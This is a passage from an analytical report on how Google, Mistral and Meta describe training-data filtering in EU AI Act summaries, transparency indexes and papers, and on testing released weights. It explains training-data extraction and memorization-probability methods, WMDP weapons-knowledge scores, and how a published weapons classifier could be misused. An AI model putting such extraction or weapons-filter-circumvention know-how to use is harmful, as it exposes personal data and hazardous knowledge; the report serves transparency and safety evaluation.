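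Google's summary for Gemma 4 is marked version 1 and dated 31 July 2026, almost four months after the model's release and two days before enforcement began. The Ministral 3 summaries are dated 31 July 2025, four months before the models came out. This is almost certainly a misprint for 2026, the year given in *Ministral 3 3B* (2026), an evaluation by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin. Meta last updated its summary for Muse Spark on 8 July 2026. These dates suggest that the companies responded more to the prospect of enforcement than to the legal duty itself.

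### Google's summary for Gemma 4

Section 3.2 of Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) begins by stating that data filtering "included" safety filtering. The next sentence says only that the process "may involve" filtering out irrelevant or harmful content, including content that is pornographic, violent or in breach of CSAM laws.

On CSAM, the summary required by law commits Google to less than the Gemma 4 model card, which Google published voluntarily. In the model card, Google states that it applied a CSAM filter at multiple stages. This doesn't contradict the summary, which says only that Google may have used such a filter, but someone who read only the summary could not conclude that Google had filtered CSAM out of Gemma 4's training data.

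The summary names pornography and violence, whereas Google's technical papers refer only to "unsafe utterances". If it said "involved" instead of "may involve", it would give a clearer account of harmful content than any of those papers.

Google probably used "may" so that the same text would be true of many models, even if it filtered their data differently. The AI Accountability Lab's *Gemma 4* (2026) found that the summary differs only minimally from the one for Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model. Google also uses almost the same sentence about pornography, violence and CSAM in section 3.1, which is about respecting copyright holders' wishes.

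A single summary also covers the whole Gemma 4 family, from small models to the 31-billion-parameter version. The lab criticizes Google for this because training can differ between models in the same family. If Google had filtered one model's data more strictly than the others', the summary would not show it.

### Mistral's summaries for Ministral 3

Mistral published a separate summary for each size of Ministral 3, but section 3.2 is the same for the 3-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions. That section describes a "multi-layered approach" with two stages.

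At the first stage, Mistral chooses public datasets that are already subject to "industry-recognized mechanisms" for excluding illegal and harmful content, so other organizations do most of the filtering at this stage. Mistral's examples are blocklists, automated classification and robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner tells crawlers which pages to avoid. Robots.txt helps owners who do not want their content used for training, but it does little to keep out illegal material, since the owner of an illegal site has no particular reason to turn crawlers away.

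At the second stage, Mistral applies its own measures, including "proprietary filters, deduplication, and safety classifiers", to remove any remaining illegal content. Mistral says that it applies these measures, while Google says only that it may apply such measures. Mistral's statement also goes further than the papers on Mistral 7B and Mixtral, which mention no safety filtering of training data. However, it describes Mistral's general practice and does not say which measures Mistral used for Ministral 3.

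The section names no category of illegal content, not even CSAM. Mistral had told Thorn it was waiting for the final details of the AI Act before adding a child safety section to its model cards, but its summary under the Act does not mention children.

Mistral lists an earlier model, Mistral Small 3.1, released in March 2025, as a dependency of Ministral 3. It used that model and Mistral Medium 3 to generate synthetic training data. As with Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark, a full account of the filtering would therefore have to include the older model's data, but Mistral has until August 2027 to publish a summary for Mistral Small 3.1.

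Mistral has also published summaries for two larger open-weight models, Mistral Large 3 and Mistral Small 4. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3.0* offers the documentation for Large 3 as a zip file. Mistral marked Large 3 as deprecated on 31 October 2026 and directs developers to Mistral Large 4 for new projects, according to Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3* (2025).

### Meta's summary for Muse Spark

Meta has published separate summaries for Muse Spark and Muse Glimmer, and both appear in the AI Accountability Lab's *Discovered Public Summaries*. In section 3.2 of the Muse Spark summary, Meta states that the training data went through "cleaning, filtering, summarization and ratings". Meta does not link these steps to illegal content, so the description could also fit a filter for badly written text.

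In the section's other sentence, Meta says it takes "proactive measures aimed at preventing" the inclusion of illegal content in training datasets, but it doesn't name a tool or a category of material. Meta was far more specific in the 2024 Llama 3 paper, where it reported scanning every training image for CSAM and named PhotoDNA.

The summary does not mention the pretraining filter that Meta credited in April 2026 for Muse Spark's refusals on biological and chemical weapons. The omission is not evidence against Meta's claim, since the form covers only illegal content.

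Meta also does not make clear which versions of Muse Spark the summary covers. It gives 8 April 2026 as the date the model went on the EU market, but says it collected training data up to June 2026. The June date cannot apply to the version released in April, so Meta may have updated the summary to cover a later version. Meta does not say whether the summary covers Muse Spark 1.2, whose weights it released in October.

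The table compares what the three companies write about filtering in these summaries.

| | Gemma 4 | Ministral 3 | Muse Spark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated without "may" | Safety filtering | Proprietary filters, de-duplication and safety classifiers, as general practice | Cleaning, filtering, summarization and ratings |
| Kinds of content named | Pornography, violence and CSAM, all after "may involve" | None beyond "illegal and harmful content" | None beyond "illegal content" |
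| Amount removed | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Error rates | Not given | Not given | Not given |

### Data sources and user data

The summaries include some facts missing from the companies' model cards and papers. Mistral says on its help pages that it does not disclose its training datasets, but its Ministral 3 summaries name Common Crawl and put the text data at more than 10 trillion tokens. Knowing that Mistral used Common Crawl helps in judging the filtering, because Common Crawl is known to contain harmful and personal material. Mistral does not say which editions it used, so outsiders cannot examine the same pages.

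The template also includes a question about user data. Meta answers that it trained Muse Spark on people's interactions with the model and data from its other services, "like Facebook and Instagram". The Muse Glimmer card had referred only to "information from Meta's products and services". Given the Muse Spark summary, this phrase is more likely to include conversations with Meta's AI assistant, but Meta may not have trained the two models on the same data.

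Mistral says it did not train Ministral 3 on interactions with the model but did use data from its other products, unless users had opted out. It mentions "strict privacy safeguards" and refers readers to its privacy policy, which does not describe its filtering in detail. Google gives chats with its Gemini apps as an example of user data, but it is referring to training "AI models" in general, so it is unclear whether it used these chats for Gemma 4.

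None of the three summaries describes how the company removes names, addresses or other personal details from user data. According to the Commission's FAQ, the template covers the type of user data and the services it came from. The FAQ refers readers to companies' privacy statements for more about personal data.

### The AI Accountability Lab's grades

The lab grades each summary for transparency, meaning how well it provides the required information, and for usefulness, meaning whether people can act on that information. The AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology* explains how this works:

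1. The researchers divided the template into separate pieces of information and wrote 242 questions about them.
2. They gave each question a weight from 1 to 25, according to how much a missing or poor answer would matter.
3. For each summary, they score the answers, multiply each score by its weight and add up the results.
4. They divide the total by the highest possible score and convert the percentage into a grade. A score of 60% earns a C+, 50% a C and 40% a D+.

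The transparency questions cover clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, and the usefulness questions cover accessibility and comprehension. The researchers chose the weights themselves, so small differences between grades mean little.

In the lab's current overview, Gemma 4 has a C+ for transparency and a C for usefulness. Mistral Large 3, Mistral Small 4 and all three sizes of Ministral 3 have a C for both. Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark each have a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. The highest grades went to smaller developers, several of which publish their full training datasets.

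The lab also scored the data-processing part separately. That part includes section 3.2, but also the questions about copyright.

| Summary | Transparency, whole | Usefulness, whole | Transparency, data processing | Usefulness, data processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 59.5% | 53.6% | 90.0% | 67.9% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 57.9% | 58.9% | 100.0% | 78.6% |
| Muse Spark | 53.6% | 48.6% | 66.0% | 48.2% |

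The Muse Spark figures come from the AI Accountability Lab's *Muse Spark* (2026). The Gemma 4 figures date from an August evaluation, when the model's transparency score was just below the threshold for a C+.

Ministral 3 received full marks for transparency on data processing even though Mistral does not name the illegal content it filters out or give any amounts. The lab judges each answer against the template, which requests only a general description. A company can therefore get a high score in this part by answering the question, even if its answer is not enough to judge the filter.

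The grades also do not show whether a summary is true. The lab assumes a summary is correct unless something in it suggests otherwise, so a company that invented a filter would get the same grade as one that described a real filter in the same words.

The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) criticizes Microsoft for writing that it "may use" certain methods to filter illegal content. It calls such language "dangerously incomplete and misleading" from a legal standpoint, because readers cannot tell whether the company took the action for a particular model. The same objection applies to Google's "may involve", yet Gemma 4 scored 100% for clarity in the data-processing part, so the lab's scores seem not to capture this problem fully.

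Its other criticisms mostly concern data sources. No provider had listed the specific websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. Mistral did not name its crawlers, which makes it harder for website owners to block them. Google mentioned sectors such as education and government in the box for large public datasets, but named no datasets. The researchers also had trouble finding the summaries, which some companies had put on pages separate from the rest of a model's documentation.

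The lab concludes that most providers are "trying to box-tick their way out" of their obligations. The evidence on data sources supports this, since companies left out details explicitly requested in the template. Vague answers in section 3.2 are as much the template's fault as the companies', because a vague answer can still meet the requirement for a "general description". The Commission could fix this by asking providers which categories they filtered, what method they used and how much they removed.

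### Missing summaries and enforcement

In early August 2026, the lab had found 39 summaries and thought 20 were missing. Its overview, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now lists 80 as found and 46 as missing. The missing summaries include those for Google's DiffusionGemma and Mistral's Devstral 2 and Devstral Small. The lab describes the list of missing summaries as preliminary, and because summaries are hard to find, some of those listed may exist.

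OpenAI's gpt-oss is also on the list. It came out three days after the duty began. Its model card, a voluntary document, contains the clearest claim of a weapons filter among the models compared in the previous section, but OpenAI appears not to have published the summary that the law requires.

The lab does not list Mistral Large 4's summary as found, under evaluation or missing, so its lists don't show whether Mistral has published one.

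According to a Euractiv report cited by the lab, the AI Office is investigating whether providers have complied. Those that haven't could face fines. An investigation might lead to fuller summaries, but it would not necessarily test the filters. *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* (Scannell, Moore and Keaveny, 2025) describes the requirement as providing an overall picture of the training data without precise details. The AI Act's recitals say that the AI Office should not check training data work by work for copyright compliance.

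### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, also published in July 2025, sets out ways for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signing it is voluntary. Google and Mistral signed. Meta refused, as its summary for Muse Spark confirms, so it must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

The code's chapter on safety and security lists filtering and cleaning training data as an example of a safety measure. It does not always require filtering, since signatories can choose other suitable measures. The chapter applies only to models that pose systemic risks. Mistral classifies Mistral Large 3 simply as a general-purpose model, so under that classification the chapter does not apply to it.

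The chapter on transparency includes a documentation form on which companies describe how they detect unsuitable data, such as CSAM or personal data that they may not lawfully use. Companies keep the form in case the AI Office requests it, but do not have to publish it. The AI Office may therefore be able to learn more about Google's and Mistral's filters than the public can.

### California's AB 2013

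California's AB 2013 also requires companies to publish information about training data. Under the current text, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)*, developers must state whether they did any "cleaning, processing, or other modification" of their datasets, and for what purpose, and whether the datasets include personal information.

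This question is broader than section 3.2 of the EU template because it is not limited to illegal content. Filtering out lawful virology papers would count as cleaning, and its purpose would be to keep the model from learning hazardous knowledge. But the law requires only a "high-level summary", so a developer could give "safety" as the purpose without going into detail.

California's law covers systems released since the start of 2022, including the first Llama, Gemma and Mistral models. Documentation for existing systems was due by 1 January 2026, well before the EU deadline for older models. The law firm Davis+Gilbert notes in *California's AI Training Data Transparency Law Takes Effect* (2026) that the law sets no specific penalty or means of enforcement. The firm reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic posted their documentation on time, "with varying degrees of detail", and that xAI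 sued to challenge the law. It does not mention Meta or Mistral.

Meta's general page about its training data is probably its response to this law, since the page's wording on data cleaning and labels closely follows the statute. If so, Meta answered the question about purpose mainly with the conditional statements quoted earlier about what its processing "may include".

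## What a checkable statement contains

A claim about filtering is checkable if an outsider could find out that it was wrong. Most of the claims described so far cannot be checked, including those in the summaries required by law. Google's statement that its filtering "may involve" removing pornography, for example, would be true even if Google had removed none.

An outsider needs six things to test a claim: a definition of what the filter was meant to remove, the method, the amount removed, the error rates, a measured effect on the model, and access to the data or the filter. Some open projects supply most of these. In the statements compared below, Meta, Google and Mistral never supply more than two in full.

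### The six points

A checkable statement defines the filtered content clearly enough for two people to agree on whether the filter should have removed a given page. Google's phrase "certain personal information" is too vague for that. If a researcher found a phone number in Gemma's training data, Google could answer that phone numbers were not among the kinds it filtered. Saying that data was filtered in line with policies on what a model should not write also leaves unclear which pages should have been removed.

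Once a company names its filtering method, outsiders can predict what the filter will miss. For example, cryptographic hashes miss resized images, and lists of obscene words miss politely worded racism. Outsiders can't make such predictions from phrases like "automated techniques" and "good practices", which could describe almost any filtering program.

The amount of data removed shows whether the filter did much. Outsiders can also compare it with what a similar filter removes from a public crawl, and ask questions if the two are far apart. The company should say whether it measured the amount before or after de-duplication, and in what unit, because 1% of documents may not be 1% of tokens. If the company says only that it "may" have removed data, outsiders have no amount to check.

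Even an exact amount does not show how much harmful material stayed in the data. To judge that, outsiders need the share of harmful documents the filter missed and the share of harmless ones it wrongly removed. Google's "rigorous" and Meta's "extensive" do not provide these figures. The test sample also has to resemble the real data. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of toxic documents and wrongly flags 10% of the others. On a test set that is half toxic, 90% of the documents it flags are toxic. On web data with 0.2% toxic documents, fewer than 2% of the flagged documents are toxic.

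A filter can remove a lot of text and hardly change the model if the remaining documents contain the same information. The clearest test is to train two models that differ only in the filter, which is affordable at moderate sizes. EleutherAI did all the pretraining for its *Deep Ignorance* experiments, on models with about 7 billion parameters, under a $476,000 computing contract. Meta partly credited a filter for Muse Spark's refusals but described no such test.

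Access lets outsiders check the other points. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access to training data. At the lowest level, outsiders can find out whether a particular document is in the data. At the next they receive a sample, and at the highest they receive the full dataset. Shen and colleagues note that no current policy requires even the lowest level. They also suggest that regulators could verify data processing by inspecting the source code, which a company could allow without publishing it. Such inspection would suit filters for CSAM and weapons knowledge, because publishing the removed material would be illegal or dangerous.

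### The Apertus filters

*Apertus* (2025) is the technical paper on a Swiss family of open-weight models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The team published its toxicity classifiers and the code for recreating the training data. The paper describes three filters, one of which is based on website owners' wishes rather than safety.

| Filter | Rule | Amount removed | Exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|
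| Opt-outs | Remove pages from sites that blocked AI crawlers as of January 2025, even if the crawl is older | About 8% of English tokens and 4% of multilingual tokens | Sites whose robots.txt file the team could not retrieve |
| Toxic text | Remove the documents with the highest toxicity scores in each of nine languages | 5% of documents per language | Code, mathematics and two collections of educational web pages |
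| Personal data | Replace email addresses, IP addresses and IBAN bank account numbers with markers | No documents, since the filter masks details and keeps the rest | Code and mathematics |

The team built the toxicity filter as follows:

1. It took public datasets in which texts have scores for five kinds of toxicity: bias based on race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, or ability, and violence and abuse.
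2. It counted a text as toxic if the total score was above zero.
3. For each language, it trained a classifier on equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic examples, and held back 10% of them to choose the best version.
4. It scored the web documents and removed the top 5%.

This gives outsiders a definition, a method and an amount, and the published code and classifiers give them access. It also shows them the filter's weaknesses. The 5% is a fixed quota, regardless of how much toxic text a language contains. If 8% of the documents in a language were toxic, even a perfect classifier would miss more than a third of them under this quota. Meta, using a different classifier, measured a toxic share of only 0.2% in Llama 2's English data. At that rate, at least 24 of every 25 documents removed would be harmless.

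A checkable statement also lists what the filter did not cover. The Apertus team did not run the toxicity filter on the educational collections because it considered them already filtered by how their creators had selected pages. The classifiers cover only nine of the 1,811 languages in the data. Because the paper states these limits, a researcher looking for leftover toxic text knows where to start.

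The personal data filter covers email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers, which all have a recognizable form, but not names, phone numbers or home addresses. A company that used this filter could truthfully write that it had removed "certain personal information", and many readers would imagine something much broader.

Outsiders can use the published material to work out figures the description omits. They can label a fresh sample of web pages, run the classifiers on it and calculate error rates by language. They can move the cutoff from 5% to 1% and read the documents that would then stay in the dataset. They can also count the phone numbers left in the processed text.

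Measuring the filter's effect on the model would take much more compute, since it means training the model again. But the Apertus team did prepare a public test of memorization by inserting passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books, into the training data between 1 and 128 times each. Anyone can download the passages and test how many repetitions it takes before the model memorizes one.

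### Olmo 3, the Common Pile and Nemotron

Some projects publish the training data itself. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute. The release includes about 9 trillion tokens of cleaned source text, the mix of roughly 6 trillion tokens chosen for pretraining, the processing code and intermediate versions of the models.

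Anyone with enough storage can therefore search the data for a home address, run a toxicity classifier over it or count the documents about a particular virus. But the published source text has already been cleaned, so an outsider would have to run the code on the original web pages to see what the earlier filters removed.

Olmo 3 also shows why a company's figure for the amount removed can mislead. After filtering, the team used experiments with small models to choose a mix of text, greatly increasing the share of web pages on science, mathematics and software. It also allowed the best-rated pages to appear up to seven times. A developer could filter out a tenth of its biology pages, use the rest twice, and end up with more biology than it started with. Outsiders could detect this in the Olmo 3 data, but not from a statement that describes only the filter.

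The small models in this experiment had 30 million parameters and trained on 3 billion tokens each. Comparing versions of the training data with models this small takes little compute, and companies could do the same to measure the effect of a toxicity filter. To measure a filter's effect on weapons knowledge, they would need larger models, because a model with 30 million parameters learns too little about any specialized subject.

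Open data also helps researchers test their tools. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) is a benchmark for methods of detecting whether a model was trained on a given text. It uses the published data for OLMo 2, the previous generation, so the right answers are known.

*The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes 8 terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text. It reports filtering out toxic text with two classifiers trained on a public dataset of labelled online comments, and it lists the processing of each source separately. Classifiers trained on online comments may misjudge old novels, and anyone can test whether these two do.

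NVIDIA's papers on its Nemotron models show that a large company can also be specific about training data. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) lists the legal texts NVIDIA prepared for pretraining and the two titles of the California Code of Regulations that it left out. It also names the AI model that wrote 5.4 million summaries of court cases. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a filter for training examples written by other AI models, some of which had promoted nationalistic narratives. The paper quotes phrases the filter searched for, such as "our values", but does not say in that passage how many examples were removed, so an outsider could build a rough copy of the filter and still not know how much difference it made. Neither passage concerns toxic text or personal data, but the same level of detail would make a safety filter easier to check.

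### The companies' statements compared

The table applies the six points to the main statements from Meta, Google and Mistral. "Yes" means that an outsider could use the information as it stands, and "partly" means that something important is missing. "No" means that the statement doesn't give the information, though the company may still have filtered its data.

| Statement | Definition | Method | Amount | Error rates | Effect | Access | Reason |
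|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 2: personal data | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | No | Meta excluded sites with a lot of personal information about private individuals but named none of them. |
| Meta, Llama 3: harmful and adult sites | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | No | Meta describes site lists and a count of obscene words without giving the lists or the cutoff. |
| Meta, Llama 3: CSAM in images | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | The category is well defined and Meta names PhotoDNA, but it does not report how many images matched. |
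| Meta, Llama 4: "data filtering" | No | No | No | No | No | No | Meta gives only the purpose, which is to safeguard the models. |
| Meta, Muse Spark: weapons | Partly | No | No | No | No | No | Meta implies a filter for biological and chemical weapons but credits three safeguards together. |
| Google, Gemma 1 to 3: unsafe text | No | Partly | No | No | No | No | Google mentions rules and classifiers for Gemma 1 but describes only what the models should not write. |
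| Google, Gemma 1 to 3: personal data | No | No | No | No | Partly | No | Google tested how often the models repeated personal data, but had no unfiltered model for comparison. |
| Google, Gemma 4: CSAM | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | No | Google names hash matching and classifiers in a separate report, and reports finding only "a number of instances". |
| Google, Gemma 4: EU summary | Partly | No | No | No | No | No | Google names pornography and violence, but "may involve" does not commit it to having removed either. |
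| Mistral, report to Thorn: nudity | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | No | Mistral says its classifiers remove all nudity from image data but withholds how well they perform. |
| Mistral, Ministral 3: EU summary | No | Partly | No | No | No | No | Mistral lists filters and safety classifiers but names no specific kind of illegal content. |
| Mistral, privacy policy: personal data | No | No | No | No | No | No | Mistral refers only to "good practices". |

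None of these statements includes the amount of data removed or the filter's error rate, although a company could give both in one sentence. The statements on CSAM are the most precise, probably because the category has a settled definition and developers can use established tools. A shared definition of hazardous biology might help companies describe weapons filters as precisely.

Most of Meta's checkable details come from its technical paper on Llama 3. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4.

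### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), an independent assessment of 13 AI companies on 100 one-point indicators, came to a similar result. Three of the indicators concern data processing. A company earns the first point by disclosing all its processing methods, the second by giving the main purpose of each, and the third by explaining how it carried out each one. The scoring guide's example for the third is matching files against NCMEC's hash database.

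Two researchers independently scored each indicator and agreed 89.4% of the time. They settled their disagreements by discussion, and the companies could then respond. Google and Meta submitted their own reports, but Mistral did not, so the researchers looked for the information in its public documents. The table shows the scores for data processing and includes IBM, the highest scorer overall, for comparison.

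| Company | Model assessed | Weights | Methods | Purpose | Techniques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | Closed | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Open | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | Closed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | Open | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Google told the researchers that it applies safety filtering to pretraining data "for our strictest policies". It listed six kinds of content that its policies cover, including hate speech and dangerous instructions, but did not say which policies were the strictest. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* gave Google no point for methods because it was unclear whether Google's list was complete. It also gave no point for techniques because Google named processes such as safety filtering without adequately describing how it implemented them.

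Meta's scores are for an open-weight model, while Google's and Mistral's are for closed models. Google might have earned a different score for Gemma. Mistral's scores also predate its summaries for Ministral 3, which contain information that the researchers could not have found in 2025.

None of the index's three indicators requires developers to disclose how much data they removed or their filters' error rates, so IBM's full marks don't show that its filters work well. Another indicator covers whether developers have measured the effect of their post-training safeguards, but it has no equivalent for pretraining filters. The index also excludes non-profit and academic developers, so it has no scores for Apertus or Olmo 3, and NVIDIA declined to take part.

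Across all 100 indicators, the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Meta lost 29 points, Mistral 37 and Google 6. Scores fell partly because the test became harder. The researchers kept only nine indicators unchanged and made several others stricter. But they also found that some companies had stopped disclosing information they used to publish.

### Reasons for disclosing less

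Mistral's reason for withholding this information is commercial. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* quotes a company help page saying that Mistral keeps its training datasets and some of its code "proprietary". This reason has some merit because the choice of data affects a model's quality, and a rival could copy a published recipe. The Olmo 3 team found that its optimized mix of web text gave small models better average results than the natural mix.

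A developer can be open and still make a competitive model. Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, an updated version that reasons at length before answering, outscored Google's Gemma 3 27B on every benchmark in Ettinger and colleagues' comparison. That does not prove that Google would lose nothing by publishing its data, because Olmo's developer is a non-profit institute with no market position to protect. IBM is a better test because it is a commercial developer, and it earned every point for disclosing how it built its model, including its data. But IBM sells mainly to other businesses, and Wan and colleagues found that such companies are consistently more open than those that sell to consumers.

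The commercial argument also applies to some of the six points more than others. A full dataset would be valuable to a competitor, but the percentage of pornographic pages that a filter missed would not help anyone build a better model. And companies can disclose more when the law requires it, as Mistral did when it named Common Crawl in its summaries for Ministral 3.

Legal exposure is a more serious reason. Wan and colleagues write that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from disclosing their training data, and mention Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of one. Shen and colleagues make the same point about California's AB 2013, which they expect the state to enforce through a general unfair competition law, with civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A company might rationally risk that penalty to avoid giving evidence to people who could sue it for far more.

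This explains why companies hide their sources, and it may also explain missing error rates for personal data. A developer that reports a filter with a 10% miss rate in effect acknowledges training on some of the personal data it was trying to remove. The same reason is weaker for withholding figures on toxic text or virology papers, most of which are legal to possess. Courts can also limit secrecy. Shen and colleagues cite a US district court ruling that let data owners inspect developers' training data for unauthorized use of their work.

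Google cites security, telling the index's researchers that detailed reports on training data could help attackers reconstruct the data or poison it by planting harmful text where the developer will collect it. This is a fair objection to publishing a list of sources, but not to publishing the number of documents removed or an error rate, since neither identifies a source.

Publishing a filter's miss rate gives attackers little help. They cannot tell from a 10% miss rate which documents the filter missed, and with open weights they can question the model directly to find out what it knows. Publishing the filter itself is riskier, because someone could run a weapons classifier over Common Crawl and use the highest-scoring pages as a reading list, or as training data to undo the filtering. The Apertus team could publish its toxicity classifiers because hateful text is already easy to find.

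Security is therefore a good reason to show a weapons filter only to vetted testers, but not to withhold its error rates. Google has accepted a similar compromise on another sensitive subject. It was one of the eight companies in the index that disclosed how they protect their model weights from theft. Wan and colleagues argue that companies can describe these measures in enough detail to earn the index's point with little or no loss of security.

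### Whether disclosure changes what companies do

Shen and colleagues argue that data transparency laws often achieve little, partly because the information they require may not serve their purpose. A person who wants to know whether a company trained on their data needs to be able to look it up, but the laws require only general descriptions. The EU template has the same problem with safety filters.

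Blankvoort and colleagues recommend that companies say explicitly when they have no information or when a field on a form does not apply. Readers would no longer have to guess what an empty field means, but they still could not check a vague answer.

Second, someone has to check that the disclosures are true. Shen and colleagues compare AI laws with American food labels. In 1994, the US Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of the products it sampled misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later stopped checking labels by random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Checking the contents of a dataset that the inspector cannot see is much harder than measuring vitamins.

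Third, accurate information may not change anyone's behaviour. Readers may not understand it, or may have no better product to choose. Companies can also respond in ways that defeat the purpose. After the United States began requiring sesame on allergen labels, more foods listed it as an ingredient, since companies were less likely to be penalised for over-reporting. An AI company could similarly give a true but useless warning that its data may contain every kind of harmful material.

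These arguments are strongest for ordinary consumers, who will rarely read a training-data summary. Developers who build on open-weight models can act on what they learn from one. When Meta disclosed that it had left toxic text in Llama 2's data, developers knew that the base model needed safety tuning. Shen and colleagues themselves recommend designing disclosures for journalists, academics and non-profits that can analyse them for the public.

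LAION-5B is the clearest case in which an outside check worked. Thiel could find links to abuse material because the dataset's image addresses were public, and LAION then removed those links. LAION's earlier description of its filters as "rigorous" would not have revealed the problem.

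## What tests on the released weights can show

Outsiders cannot search the training data of Llama, Gemma or Mistral models, but they can download the models and test them. A test can prove that a filter missed something, but rarely that a developer used no filter, because a model may have learned the same facts from documents the filter was never meant to remove. On a public test of biology related to weapons, Meta's Muse Glimmer and Google's Gemma 4 score far higher than models trained on data that researchers had filtered. Meta and Google therefore very probably did not remove most of the knowledge this test covers, though they may have removed rarer and more dangerous material.

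### Testing a base model

A base model is the best one to test because its developer hasn't yet trained it to refuse. If it can't complete a sentence about a laboratory method, it probably never learned the method. A post-trained model that gives no answer may have learned the method but been trained not to describe it.

Meta released base versions of Llama 2, 3 and 4, Google released them for the first three Gemma generations, and Mistral released them for Mistral 7B, Mixtral and Ministral 3. Meta's list of released files for Muse Glimmer does not include a base version, so anyone testing what the model learned in pretraining has to work around its safety training.

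Having the weights makes a model easier to test. A researcher can read the probability the model assigns to every possible next token, and so compare the four answers to a multiple-choice question without having the model write one. A model that would refuse to answer still assigns each option a probability, although safety training can shift these probabilities. A researcher can also train the model further and see what changes.

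### Extracting text from Llama and Mistral models

Google and Meta tested for memorization by prompting their models with passages from the training data, which outsiders don't have. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues found a way around this in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*:

1. They prompted each model with a few words taken from Wikipedia and let it continue freely.
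2. They combined several public datasets into about nine terabytes of web text, as a substitute for the unknown training data.
3. They counted output as memorized if at least 50 tokens in a row matched this text word for word.

The method extracted training text from the first Llama models and from Mistral 7B. A 50-token match is very unlikely to be a coincidence, so it is strong evidence that the model trained on a copy of the passage. The results are minimums because the substitute dataset used to check for matches lacks some of the text the models trained on.

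Nasr and colleagues also found real people's contact details in text they extracted from ChatGPT, a closed model. They counted personal details in ChatGPT's output, not in Llama's or Mistral's, so the count does not measure how well Meta or Mistral filtered personal data.

Newer methods calculate how likely a model is to reproduce a passage, instead of generating text and checking whether the passage appears. The researcher multiplies the probabilities the model gives to each correct token. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 98.6%, the chance of reproducing the whole passage is 0.986⁵⁰, or about 50%. In 2025, A. Feder Cooper and colleagues applied this method to books and found that Llama 3.1 70B had at least a 50% chance of reproducing each of a set of excerpts that together covered about 42% of the first Harry Potter novel. For the largest Llama 1 model, the figure was about 4%.

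Llama 3.1 memorized far more of this book than Llama 1, although Meta described much more filtering for Llama 3 than for Llama 2. None of the filters Meta described would remove a popular novel. The comparison shows that extraction results depend heavily on how much text a model trained on and how often passages recurred, as well as on filtering.

A researcher could use the same calculation to look for personal data. Suppose someone agrees to a test of their phone number, which appears on an old web page. The researcher puts the real number and 9,999 random ones into the sentence from that page and compares the probabilities the model assigns to them. The real number has a one in 10,000 chance of ranking first by coincidence, provided that the random numbers are equally plausible, for example because they share its area code.

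Even this result would not disprove the companies' statements about their filters, which are too vague to rule it out. A negative result would be even weaker evidence, because a model can train on a phone number once without memorizing it.

### WMDP scores

Weapons knowledge is easier to test for than personal data because there is a standard set of questions, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). It has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology and 408 on chemistry. They are meant to cover facts that are related to weapons but not dangerous in themselves. One question asks which viral vector efficiently transfers genes into cells.

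The table shows scores from Meta's card for Muse Glimmer, and scores for Muse Spark and Llama 4 Maverick from Meta's April safety report. Qwen3.6-27B is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score 25% on average. The "above chance" columns show what percentage of the remaining 75 points each model scored. For Muse Glimmer in biology, this is (86.5 − 25) / 75, or 82%.

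| Model | Biology | Biology, above chance | Chemistry | Chemistry, above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer | 86.5% | 82% | 75.2% | 67% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 85.9% | 81% | 80.5% | 74% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 84.8% | 80% | 74.8% | 66% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85.9% | 81% | 77.1% | 69% |
| Kimi K3 | 89.1% | 85% | 84.2% | 79% |
| Muse Spark | 88.4% | 85% | 85.6% | 81% |

Muse Glimmer and Gemma 4 score about the same in biology. They differ by 0.6 points, or about eight questions, and on a test of this length each score is uncertain by about two points either way.

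Gemma 4's lead in chemistry is larger, at about 22 questions. Qwen3.6-27B, a model of similar size from an unrelated developer, scored almost the same as Muse Glimmer. The gap could therefore come from ordinary differences in training data just as easily as from Meta filtering out more chemistry than Google did.

Muse Spark is the only Meta model in the table for which Meta claims a pretraining filter related to weapons, and it has the highest chemistry score. Despite the claimed filter, it tied with Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro in chemistry and scored 4.6 points higher than OpenAI's GPT-5.4, though those models may have had filters too. Meta tested the helpful-only version of Muse Spark, so safety training should have had little effect on the result.

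Meta considers the test largely saturated, meaning leading models score too close to the top for it to distinguish between them. One group of experts averaged about 60% on a subset of the questions.

### Models with a known filter

A high score is more informative when there is a filtered model to compare it with. For *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, varying how it filtered the data for biology content.

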